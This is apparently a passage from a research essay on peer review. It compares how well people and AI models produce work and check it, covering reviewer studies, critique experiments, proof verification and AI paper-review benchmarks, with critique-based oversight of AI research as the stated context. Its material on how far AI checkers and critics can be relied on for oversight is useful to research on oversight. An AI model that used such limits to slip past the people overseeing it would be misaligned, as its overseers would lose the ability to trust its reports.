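Senior members of the conference committee rated each review as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which reviewers were in the experiment. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers' 2.08. Novices rated their own expertise lower than regular reviewers did, but were just as confident in their reviews. Confidence was a weak sign of reliability at ICLR too, where confident reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than others did.

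The novices had several advantages over regular reviewers. They reviewed three papers each instead of an average of 5.4, and the papers matched their interests more closely. They also received extra reminders and could ask a senior researcher for help. Many of their first drafts commented on the authors instead of the paper, and the organisers asked them to fix this.

Some of the difference may also come from enthusiasm. At NeurIPS 2020, first-time reviewers who had not been specially selected or mentored received higher ratings than experienced ones. Stelmakh and colleagues accept that people may work harder on their first reviews, but point out that the gap in their own experiment was considerably larger.

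About three in five candidates did not pass the entrance test, so the experiment shows what carefully chosen novices can do with help. Among the regular reviewers, the volunteers were mostly early in their careers, and their reviews averaged 2.02. The reviewers the organisers invited were generally more senior, and their reviews averaged 2.11. Junior reviewers who had neither the entrance test nor mentoring therefore did slightly worse than senior ones.

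The entrance test also allows a comparison between producing research and criticising it. Of the 52 successful candidates, 77% had published something and 23% met the conference's publication requirement for volunteers, compared with 72% and 24% of the whole group of 134. The people who judged the reviews could not see this information. Publication records were therefore almost no help in predicting who would write a good review, although the group was small and few of its members had had time to publish much.

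### What the ratings leave out

All of these studies depend on someone's opinion of a review, and none counted the errors that reviewers found. A highly rated review can still miss many errors, because an editor who has not spotted an error cannot mark the reviewer down for missing it. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated 68% of the reviews in Callaham and Tercier's study as superior or outstanding. A few years earlier, reviewers for the same journal had missed most of the major errors in the fake migraine paper.

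Ratings can also reflect things other than quality. ICML did not define "quality" for the people rating its reviews, and the novices' reviews were about two-thirds longer than the regular reviewers'. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that raters may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. At a computer vision conference in 2012, authors tended to find longer reviews slightly more helpful, but *Peer reviews of peer reviews* points out that this does not show whether the longer reviews were better or only looked better. Several studies also found that authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers.

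*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (Proctor, Dada and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors agree only modestly when they rate the same review. Inconsistent ratings make any real difference between groups of reviewers harder to detect, so expertise could matter more than these studies suggest.

The study by Cole and colleagues, which did count errors, gives some support to this. Published researchers who spent at least the median time on the stem cell paper found more than twice as many discrepancies as the average reader. But this group was selected for time spent as well as experience, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from experience.

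### How closeness to a topic changes judgement

A senior scientist may know little about the work they are reviewing. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, separated seniority from knowledge of the topic in a grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 faculty members, some of whom worked on the disease in question, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. The researchers measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

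The evaluators closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did. The researchers assigned proposals at random, so differences in proposal quality cannot explain the gap. Junior and senior evaluators showed the same pattern.

Scores fell steadily the closer an evaluator's own work was to the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. Specialists might instead be marking down their rivals, but then the harshest scores should have come mainly from evaluators who worked on almost the same thing. The steady decline makes rivalry less likely without ruling it out, and nobody checked whether the specialists' criticisms were correct.

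The distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than the specialists' scores, so the distant evaluators were probably not just guessing more. They seem to overlook the same kinds of problem as each other and to be too generous as a group. Averaging more of their scores would not fix that.

The choice of evaluators changed the ranking considerably. Ranking the 150 proposals using only the closest evaluators' scores moved a typical proposal about 32 places from its original rank. Two random rankings would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the movement is probably noise, because a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable.

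Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH evaluators knew more about the quality of projects in their own area but were also more biased about them. Their knowledge improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them, so replacing these evaluators with impartial outsiders could make decisions worse.

Li found a bias in favour of familiar work, the opposite of the harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found. Applicants who had cited members of the NIH committee were more likely to get funding. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because NIH evaluators knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together. Both studies suggest that specialists notice things outsiders miss, but their scores can be too high or too low for other reasons.

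Career stage made almost no difference to how often reviewers agreed in a much larger study of ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. Since 2021, most teams applying for time on the telescope have had to nominate one member, who may be a student, to rank ten other proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) measured how often two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals put them in the same order. They did so between 55.7% and 56.9% of the time, depending on their career stages, compared with 50% by chance. Students and the most senior astronomers agreed with each other least, but only by about one percentage point.

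Before 2021, ALMA used panels made up mainly of senior researchers to review proposals. Panel members' initial opinions, before discussion, agreed about as often as those of the newer, more mixed group of reviewers. If reviewers' opinions are normally distributed, agreement of around 56% implies a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' opinions, similar to the figures for many research funders. Most of what goes into a ranking is therefore specific to the reviewer, whether student or professor.

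ALMA's reviewers also rated one another's comments without knowing who wrote them. They considered 54% of the comments high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. The ratings were similar at every career stage, and similar for people who worked in the proposal's field and people who said they knew little or nothing about the topic. But someone outside the field can write a clear and specific comment that is wrong, and the person rating it may not notice. And the reviewers were ranking plans by scientific merit, so the results are weak evidence of who is best at finding errors in finished work.

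### Whether reviewers need more ability or more focus

Trials of ways to improve reviewing can help show whether reviewers miss errors because they can't spot them or because they never look for them. Training helped *BMJ* reviewers only slightly, and the benefit shrank over the following months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the results of 22 randomised trials and found that training had no clear overall effect on the quality of reviews.

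Most of the training in these trials was light, and in some, reviewers only received the editor's rating of their work. Proctor and colleagues argue that longer and more structured programmes might work better, and suggest testing people on manuscripts with known problems and teaching whatever they miss. The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence they cite comes from short courses, which had little lasting effect.

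Making reviewers more accountable, by telling them that the authors or other reviewers would learn their names, also helped only slightly. In trials, these signed reviews scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than anonymous ones, which would put the average signed review ahead of about 56% of anonymous reviews. The trials did not clearly show that reviewers spent more time on them. The earlier *BMJ* study of reviewers' traits also found that the time reviewers reported spending did not predict the quality of their reviews. Simply asking reviewers to try harder therefore looks unpromising.

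Adding a specialist worked better. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly divided the manuscripts into four groups. In one group the journal added a statistical reviewer, in another it suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist, in a third it did both, and in the fourth it did neither. Two evaluators who did not know which group each manuscript was in scored 115 manuscripts before and after review on 36 aspects of quality, giving totals between 36 and 180.

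The average manuscript started at 84.5 points. Manuscripts without a statistical reviewer improved by four to five points during review, while those with one improved by 9.1 or 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimate that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points and that suggesting a checklist added 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. The largest gains from the statistical reviewer were in quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design.

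Some of this gain may have come from having a third reviewer of any kind. The trial could not test this because no manuscript went to three clinical reviewers. Manuscripts sent to a statistical reviewer also improved more in style and organisation, which do not require a statistician. The scale mainly measures how well authors describe their research, so a paper can score higher and still have a fatal flaw.

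The result for checklists may be weak because reviewers didn't use them. The journal sent reviewers a letter saying that a checklist might be useful, but nobody asked whether they had used it.

### Giving novices specific questions

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested a tool that made reviewers answer every question on a checklist. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. After an online training module, each spent up to about half an hour on one manuscript that a journal had already reviewed and later published.

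The COBPeer tool covered nine items. Eight came from the CONSORT guideline. One of these was whether the authors explained how they had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. For each of these eight, the tool listed the exact details a report should contain, and the novice marked whether they were there. For the ninth, the novice compared the trial's main outcome in the manuscript with the one in a public registry, to see whether the researchers had switched it.

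Two experienced researchers judged which items in each manuscript were inadequate. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the first-round comments from the journals' own reviewers. They measured sensitivity (also called recall), the share of inadequate items that reviewers reported, and specificity, the share of adequate items that reviewers did not flag.

| Item | Sensitivity, novices with tool | Sensitivity, usual review | Specificity, novices with tool | Specificity, usual review |
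|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items | 84% | 19% | 63% | 80% |
| Concealing the next treatment | 82% | 8% | 72% | 88% |
| Generating the random sequence | 76% | 34% | 85% | 77% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 95% | 88% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 11% | 77% | 98% |

The novices found more than four times as many of the problems as the usual reviewers did, but they also raised more false alarms. They reported about three real problems and two false ones per manuscript. The usual reviewers reported fewer than two per manuscript in total, and most of those were false.

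The novices found 84% of the real problems. Picking items at random, with the same number of false alarms, would have found about 37%, so the novices were doing more than objecting to more items. The usual reviewers objected to 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, which is no better than chance on these questions. Of the novices' objections, 59% were correct, compared with 38% for usual review.

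This comparison is very favourable to the novices, because they only had to check these nine items, while the journals' reviewers had to assess a whole paper and had not been asked about the items. On the other hand, the journals had an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript, and the study counted a problem as found if any one of them noticed it. Because no experienced reviewers used the tool, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the training, the tool or having a single task. It does show that experience was not necessary for finding most of these problems.

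The tool worked best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the manuscript gave a registration number. It worked badly for harms to patients, where the novices rated nearly every manuscript inadequate, including 44 of the 48 that were adequate, so their answers to that question would not help an editor.

Finding a switched outcome mainly requires opening the registry and comparing two descriptions. The usual reviewers caught only four of the 36 switches, while the novices caught 22. This is good evidence that reviewers miss some serious problems because they do not look for them rather than because they cannot recognise them.

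### Who has to know what to look for

The evidence that general seniority makes someone a better reviewer is consistently weak. There is more evidence that knowing research methods helps, but the findings conflict. Statistical training predicted better reviews at the *BMJ* but not clearly at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and adding a statistical reviewer improved papers at *Medicina Clínica*. The results at the last two journals may differ because *Medicina Clínica* brought in statistical reviewers to cover the methods, while statisticians at *Annals* served as ordinary reviewers and judged the whole paper. Specialist knowledge may help most when reviewers are asked to apply it.

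Specific questions made the largest difference, but expertise is still necessary. People who understood how trials go wrong had to write the checklist the novices used, and two experienced researchers had to decide which of the novices' objections were correct. An overseer of AI research on a new problem may have no such checklist, because nobody yet knows how that research usually goes wrong.

A checklist also mostly tests what authors say they did. In the invented drug trial, the researchers assigned patients by odd and even dates but wrote that they had done so randomly. A novice using the checklist would probably notice that the report did not explain how they had generated or concealed the allocation sequence, and the authors would then have to supply the details. Honest authors who had not realised that using dates was a problem would reveal the flaw in their answer, but dishonest ones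 could describe a proper method they had never used, and the novice would mark the item as adequate.

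## Whether people and AI models catch errors they would make themselves

Peer review studies almost never measure how well the same people produce and check work, which would directly test whether critiquing is easier than producing. Writing a paper takes months, so nobody asks reviewers to produce one for comparison, and new research has no answer key for counting their errors. The direct evidence comes from smaller tasks, such as logic puzzles, grammar tests, trivia questions and competition mathematics. Much of the recent evidence concerns AI models, which can attempt and check many tasks cheaply.

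### Scoring and fresh readers

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the scoring, as studies of spreadsheet errors show. Raymond Panko reviewed many experiments and found that people typically get 1% to 5% of their formulas wrong. In his 1999 study *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, students looking for planted errors caught about 63% of them when working alone and 83% in groups of three.

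Whether checking looks easier than producing depends on how errors are counted. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 formulas, four of them wrong, and a checker catches 63% of the wrong ones without raising any false alarms. The checker judges 98.5 formulas correctly on average, while the author got 96 right, so checking looks easier by this measure. But someone who approved every formula without looking would also judge 96 correctly. Checking looks harder if we compare the 37% of wrong formulas that the checker misses with the 4% of all formulas that the author got wrong.

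A second difficulty is that the checker is usually a different person from the author, and a second person's independent attempt can expose errors even if checking is no easier than producing. Suppose two people each have an 80% chance of solving a problem, and their mistakes are independent. When the first person gets it wrong, the second will still get it right 80% of the time, and comparing their answers will then show that at least one is wrong.

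Mistakes are rarely independent. Three people who each catch 63% of errors would together catch 95% if they missed errors independently, but Panko's groups of three caught only 83%.

### People judging their own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tricked people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Online, 237 participants solved five logic puzzles, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer.

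For one puzzle, the researchers showed participants their own answer and argument as if they were someone else's, next to a different answer presented as their own. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

Of the 108 remaining participants, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figures were 69% and 43%.

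The share of these participants with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but much of that rise is due to the experiment's design. The researchers told everyone who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, so 59% would have ended up with the right answer if participants had dismissed every argument they saw.

Better evidence comes from how well people told good arguments from bad ones. The average of the share of bad arguments they rejected and the share of good ones they accepted was 62% in the first experiment and 63% in the second, compared with 50% for random guessing.

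The second experiment also measured how critical people were while producing arguments. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change their minds. Those who later missed the swap changed 20% of their wrong answers and kept 76% of their right ones, so the same average is 48%. They therefore did no better than chance at correcting their answers while defending them, but somewhat better than chance when they thought the arguments were someone else's. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, because the share of right answers fell between their first and second attempts.

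Discover magazine's article on the study, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that people who noticed the swap had usually done well on the puzzles, so the others may not have been paying much attention. This limits how far the result applies to careful experts. But inattention throughout the experiment would not explain why people rejected more bad arguments than good ones.

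Participants also believed they had chosen a different answer, so the experiment can't show whether they were responding to the argument being someone else's or to their disagreement with its answer. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement explains the result, citing earlier research in which people were less critical of any argument whose conclusion they accepted, whoever had made it. If so, a reviewer who likes a paper's conclusion may be nearly as lenient as its author. That would fit the trial in which reviewers found half as many planted errors when the treatment appeared to work.

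### People who lack the knowledge to check

Checking more carefully helps less when someone does not know what a correct answer looks like. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the students who scored lowest on a grammar test were later worse at grading other students' tests than those who scored highest. The grades given by the bottom quarter had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter.

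The study is better known for its findings on how people rated their own ability. Across its experiments, participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, argued that much of this pattern is statistical. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25, even if self-knowledge did not depend on skill. This criticism does not apply in the same way to the grading result, which did not rely on self-ratings, but that result came from small groups of graders.

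Proofs are harder to judge than grammar because a correct conclusion can follow from a faulty argument. Annie and John Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates whether four student-written arguments proved a simple theorem about multiples of three. Fewer than half of the students' first verdicts were right. After interviewers asked them to reread and discuss the arguments, about four in five verdicts were right. Experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid. When Inglis and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a short proof from undergraduate calculus, about a quarter called it valid and the rest invalid.

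The two studies show that even short arguments can be difficult to check, but not that checking them is harder than producing them, because neither study had people write the proof themselves.

### Models criticising their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained one AI model to write summaries, detect whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. They call these abilities generation, discrimination and critique. Because the model had the same training for all three, any difference in performance should come from the tasks rather than from differences in knowledge.

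The researchers put the abilities on one scale by measuring how much each helped them choose good summaries. The model wrote two summaries. To test discrimination, the researchers kept the one the model rated less likely to be flawed. To test critique, the model criticised both, people judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaws. People then compared the chosen summary with the first one the model wrote.

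If a tie counts as half a win, a useless judge would score 50% on this test and a perfect one 75%. Half the time the first summary is the better one, and a perfect judge ties by choosing it. The other half of the time, it wins by choosing the second. A judge that approves everything would score only 50%, which solves the scoring problem in the spreadsheet example.

When models chose among their own attempts, using either discrimination or critique, the results were better than those from a single attempt, except on tasks the models could not do at all. This supports the claim that critiquing is easier than producing when critic and producer are equally skilled, because the models had some ability to tell which of their own attempts was better.

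On summaries, discrimination worked better than critique, and the difference did not shrink as the models improved. Saunders and colleagues suggest that models may detect flaws they cannot or do not describe. That would be a problem for critique-based oversight, because people can confirm a flaw only if the critique describes it. They also raise the possibility that the model used clues other than flaws, such as a writing style it associated with weaker summaries. Discrimination also worked better than critique on 3-SAT, but critique worked better on adding numbers and answering questions about a text.

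In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. The stronger models were still better at criticising their own work. The researchers describe model size as improving critique more than summary-writing, but they saw no strong reason to think this would always be true.

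Finding a flaw did not give the models a large advantage in fixing it. Larger models improved their summaries by using the best of several criticisms, but writing several new summaries and picking the best worked about as well with roughly the same amount of computation.

Model criticisms also helped people report about 50% more flaws, but those people could have been accepting bad criticisms. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and later judge what other evaluators had found.

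| | Without model criticisms | With model criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Recall therefore rose with almost no loss of precision, but evaluators still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Across the whole experiment, the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws found, and most of the models' criticisms were about something the summary had left out. The task was also fairly easy and took people up to about ten minutes, so the result does not show how much models would help with work that people struggle to judge at all.

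### Models that seemed better at producing than judging

Some studies of slightly later models appeared to find the opposite of the asymmetry claim. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. In one version of each task, the models and people wrote an answer, and in the other they chose one from a list. On ten of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them.

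This comparison was between models and people, so a model that did better than people at writing and worse than them at choosing could still be more accurate at choosing than at writing. The image models in the same study were more accurate at choosing than at producing.

The study also found that the difficulty of checking depends on how subtle the errors are. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it chose correctly every time when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A test with crude errors can therefore make checking look much easier than it is.

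*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) compared models' answers to 905 trivia questions with their judgements of other models' answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but was right about only 80% of the answers it judged. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM-2, a Google model, did better at judging than answering, with 70% of its judgements and 66% of its answers correct.

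These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right. The last column below shows what each judge would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. These scores are approximate because the study left out answers the judge declined to rate.

| Judge | Whose answers it judged | Judge's accuracy | Always giving the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 88% | 79% |
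| GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13b | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | PaLM-2 | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | 33% | 54% |
| PaLM-2 | GPT-3.5 | 79% | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | GPT-4 | 79% | 88% |
| PaLM-2 | Vicuna-13b | 52% | 54% |

Only GPT-4 consistently did better than giving every answer the same verdict. PaLM-2 never did, although it looked better at judging than at answering. It did well mainly because most of the answers it judged were right.

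The models also gave wrong verdicts between 21% and 24% of the time when they judged answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. The instructions asked for a simple verdict, so the models might have done better if they had worked out their own answer first.

More recent work on facts suggests that checking is easier than producing. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to check invented facts before they could produce them. The models were allowed to reason before answering, and the scoring gave equal weight to true and false statements. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

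GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage they could check a fact but not produce it, and with the most they could do both. A model that can check a fact but not produce it may therefore have only partly learned it.

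Recognising facts is only one of the kinds of checking that Davidson and colleagues distinguish, and it is rarely enough to judge a proof or a research paper.

### Models checking mathematical proofs

Proofs are a closer test of the checking that research needs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error.

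Each model then checked its own solutions. The researchers compared its solve rate (the share of steps it wrote correctly) with its verification rate (the share of steps on which its verdict matched the experts'). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which the researchers take as evidence that checking tends to be easier than solving.

This is a weak test, because a model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. To verify at a higher rate than it solves, a model only needs to reject slightly more wrong steps than correct ones.

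The table gives the study's more detailed results. It covers all 200 solutions, regardless of who wrote them, and includes two models that checked solutions but didn't write any.

| Checker | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught | All steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
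| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% | 58% |

Llama-3.3-70B judged more steps correctly than a checker that approved everything, but it missed nine in ten wrong steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, which is evidence that models can recognise many errors of the kind they make.

Anyone relying on a proof needs all of it to be correct, and only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. GPT-5 approved 36 of those 42 and 10 of the 158 flawed solutions, so 22% of the solutions it approved were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 41 of the correct solutions and 65 of the flawed ones, so 61% of those it approved were flawed.

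GPT-5 was better at rejecting flawed solutions than at finding where they first went wrong. When it marked these solutions step by step, it rejected 94% of them but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 68%. When the researchers asked it directly for the first wrong step, it was right 63% of the time.

The results give little sign that models are especially bad at catching their own errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, and all three models caught the largest share in Claude's. How obvious the author's mistakes were seems to have mattered more than whether the checker was also the author. A checker other than the author may still help, but the experiment did not isolate that benefit.

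Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at checking solutions. Pandit and colleagues think that finding errors in solutions to hard problems may require some ability to solve those problems. Reasoning for longer raised the model gpt-oss-120B's score for balancing approvals and rejections from 61 to 75 out of 100. For a smaller version, taking a majority vote among several quick checks made almost no difference, probably because the checks shared the same weaknesses.

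People took an average of 90 minutes to grade each of these proofs and 63 minutes for each later review, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write a proof. Checking can therefore take longer than producing when a person checks an AI system's work.

### Writing the checks

The models discussed so far only had to judge finished work. Checking work at scale may instead require someone to write an answer key or a set of software tests for judging every future attempt. Writing tests that every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails is very different from writing one correct program. People who write tests do face this problem, although Wentworth's critics objected to a similar comparison in his halting example.

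In one test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models checked 15 words against a rule, such as "contains a double letter", either by judging the words one at a time or by listing all the words that fitted. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

The models scored about 0.99 when they could write the rule as a short computer program, so they understood it but had trouble producing the complete list at once. Reasoning step by step also reduced GPT-5.1's gap from 0.26 to 0.01.

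On 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging solutions than at writing tests for them. It judged individual solutions with an F1 of 0.90, but its tests scored 0.59 on the same solutions. The tests rejected 97% of wrong solutions, but they also rejected 58% of correct ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and test writing for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

The main fault in the tests was that their expected results were wrong. A test gives a program some input and compares the output with the right answer, so the test's writer has to work out that answer. Writing a check therefore involves producing a solution. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected results with those from a program known to be correct, the share of one model's test sets that accepted that program rose from 21% to 69%, and the corrected test sets still rejected about 95% of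 wrong solutions. Researchers can't make this correction when working on an unsolved problem, because they have no correct program to run.

Models also struggled to notice when an answer key was incomplete. After subtracting false alarms, they detected about 30% of the wrong answers that researchers had added to a key but only 9% of the right answers that researchers had removed, and the 9% could be due to chance. Someone can check an answer that is on the list, but has to know what should be there to notice that one is missing. Journal reviewers had similar trouble with trial reports, often failing to ask for missing details about randomisation and blinding.

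Newer models have the same weakness on more realistic work. For *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote programs to check work on 222 tasks, such as fixing software or handling a bank customer's request. The models had the same instructions and access as someone doing the task. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 attempts, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

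The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid attempts, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall result, rejecting 95% of invalid attempts and accepting 67% of valid ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task, so a useless check can still have a high rate of catching errors.

In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a program to check solutions but left a harmless request to look up a customer's past disputes out of its list of permitted actions. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because each included that request. The model had tested the program on its own solution, which also left out the request, and that test had failed for a different reason. In other tasks, the model's tests passed because they used only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumptions.

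The study by Yin and colleagues shows why being able to do a task, or to judge one attempt at it, is not enough to write a reliable check. A model can complete the banking task without looking up past disputes, but its check also has to allow for a solution that looks them up. The study does not show that writing checks is harder than doing the work, because it did not compare how well the models write checks with how often they complete the tasks.

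## Finding a flaw and confirming one that someone else has found

People and AI models both miss many flaws when they search for them unaided. Critique-based oversight could still work if a model searches for flaws and people can tell its correct criticisms from its false ones.

Christiano made this narrower claim about security holes. The flaw that the nurse described in the invented drug trial, involving odd and even dates, is also hard to find but easy to confirm.

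A person supervising a model can only confirm the flaws the model finds. If the model finds 70% of a paper's flaws and the person accepts 90% of its correct criticisms, together they catch 63% of the flaws.

### What AI reviewers find

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes.

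The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model several times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (registering a research plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without these statements, readers can't tell whether the researchers reported only their most favourable results, but no system pointed out that they were missing. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them, so they seem to share a tendency to overlook omissions. Human reviewers have a similar tendency and often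 fail to ask for missing details about randomisation.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, in the run where it caught 71 errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as recall. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, then tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%.

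Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and fetch papers, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers simply asked it for a referee report, and 61% when they told it in detail what to check. With the short request, it wrote no programs to check the papers' calculations.

Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never fetched a cited paper. It found 27% of the astrophysics errors about what other papers had shown, while Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. Models therefore miss some errors because they do not look for them. Human reviewers did the same when they failed to compare a trial's main outcome with the public registry.

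For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. Other models and automated checks judged the criticisms, and they did not count ambiguous ones as false. Skepthical's own mathematics checker also judged the mathematical criticisms, which might have favoured Skepthical.

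*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to Litvak's on papers from eight fields. The best system caught 72% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83%.

An earlier test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used only errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Xi and colleagues created 713 altered machine learning papers and asked models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but its top three choices included the error only 19% of the time, and its top ten only 39%. Xi and colleagues want such lists to guide human reviewers, who would check the passages themselves, though most of those passages would not contain a planted error.

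### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real errors instead of planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, consists of 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged a total of 91 errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on some of the same errors. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of these errors. Their Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, caught 89.7%.

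Some of this apparent progress comes from the choice of errors. Google used only 29 errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. The full benchmark also includes 27 duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of these in four attempts.

| System | Errors tested | Attempts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All 91 | 1 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 48 that do not depend on figures | 1 | 34.6% |
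| o3 | 37 in equations and proofs | 4 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 in equations and proofs | 1 | 55.2% |
| Paper Assistant Tool | The same 29 | Many coordinated requests | 89.7% |

The scoring also differed. Google accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while Son and colleagues also required the model to give the error's correct location. The newer systems are probably better at finding errors, but by less than the gap between 21.1% and 89.7% suggests.

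Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported matched one that the paper's authors had acknowledged. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms, because their case studies suggested that the models were very unlikely to have found other genuine errors.

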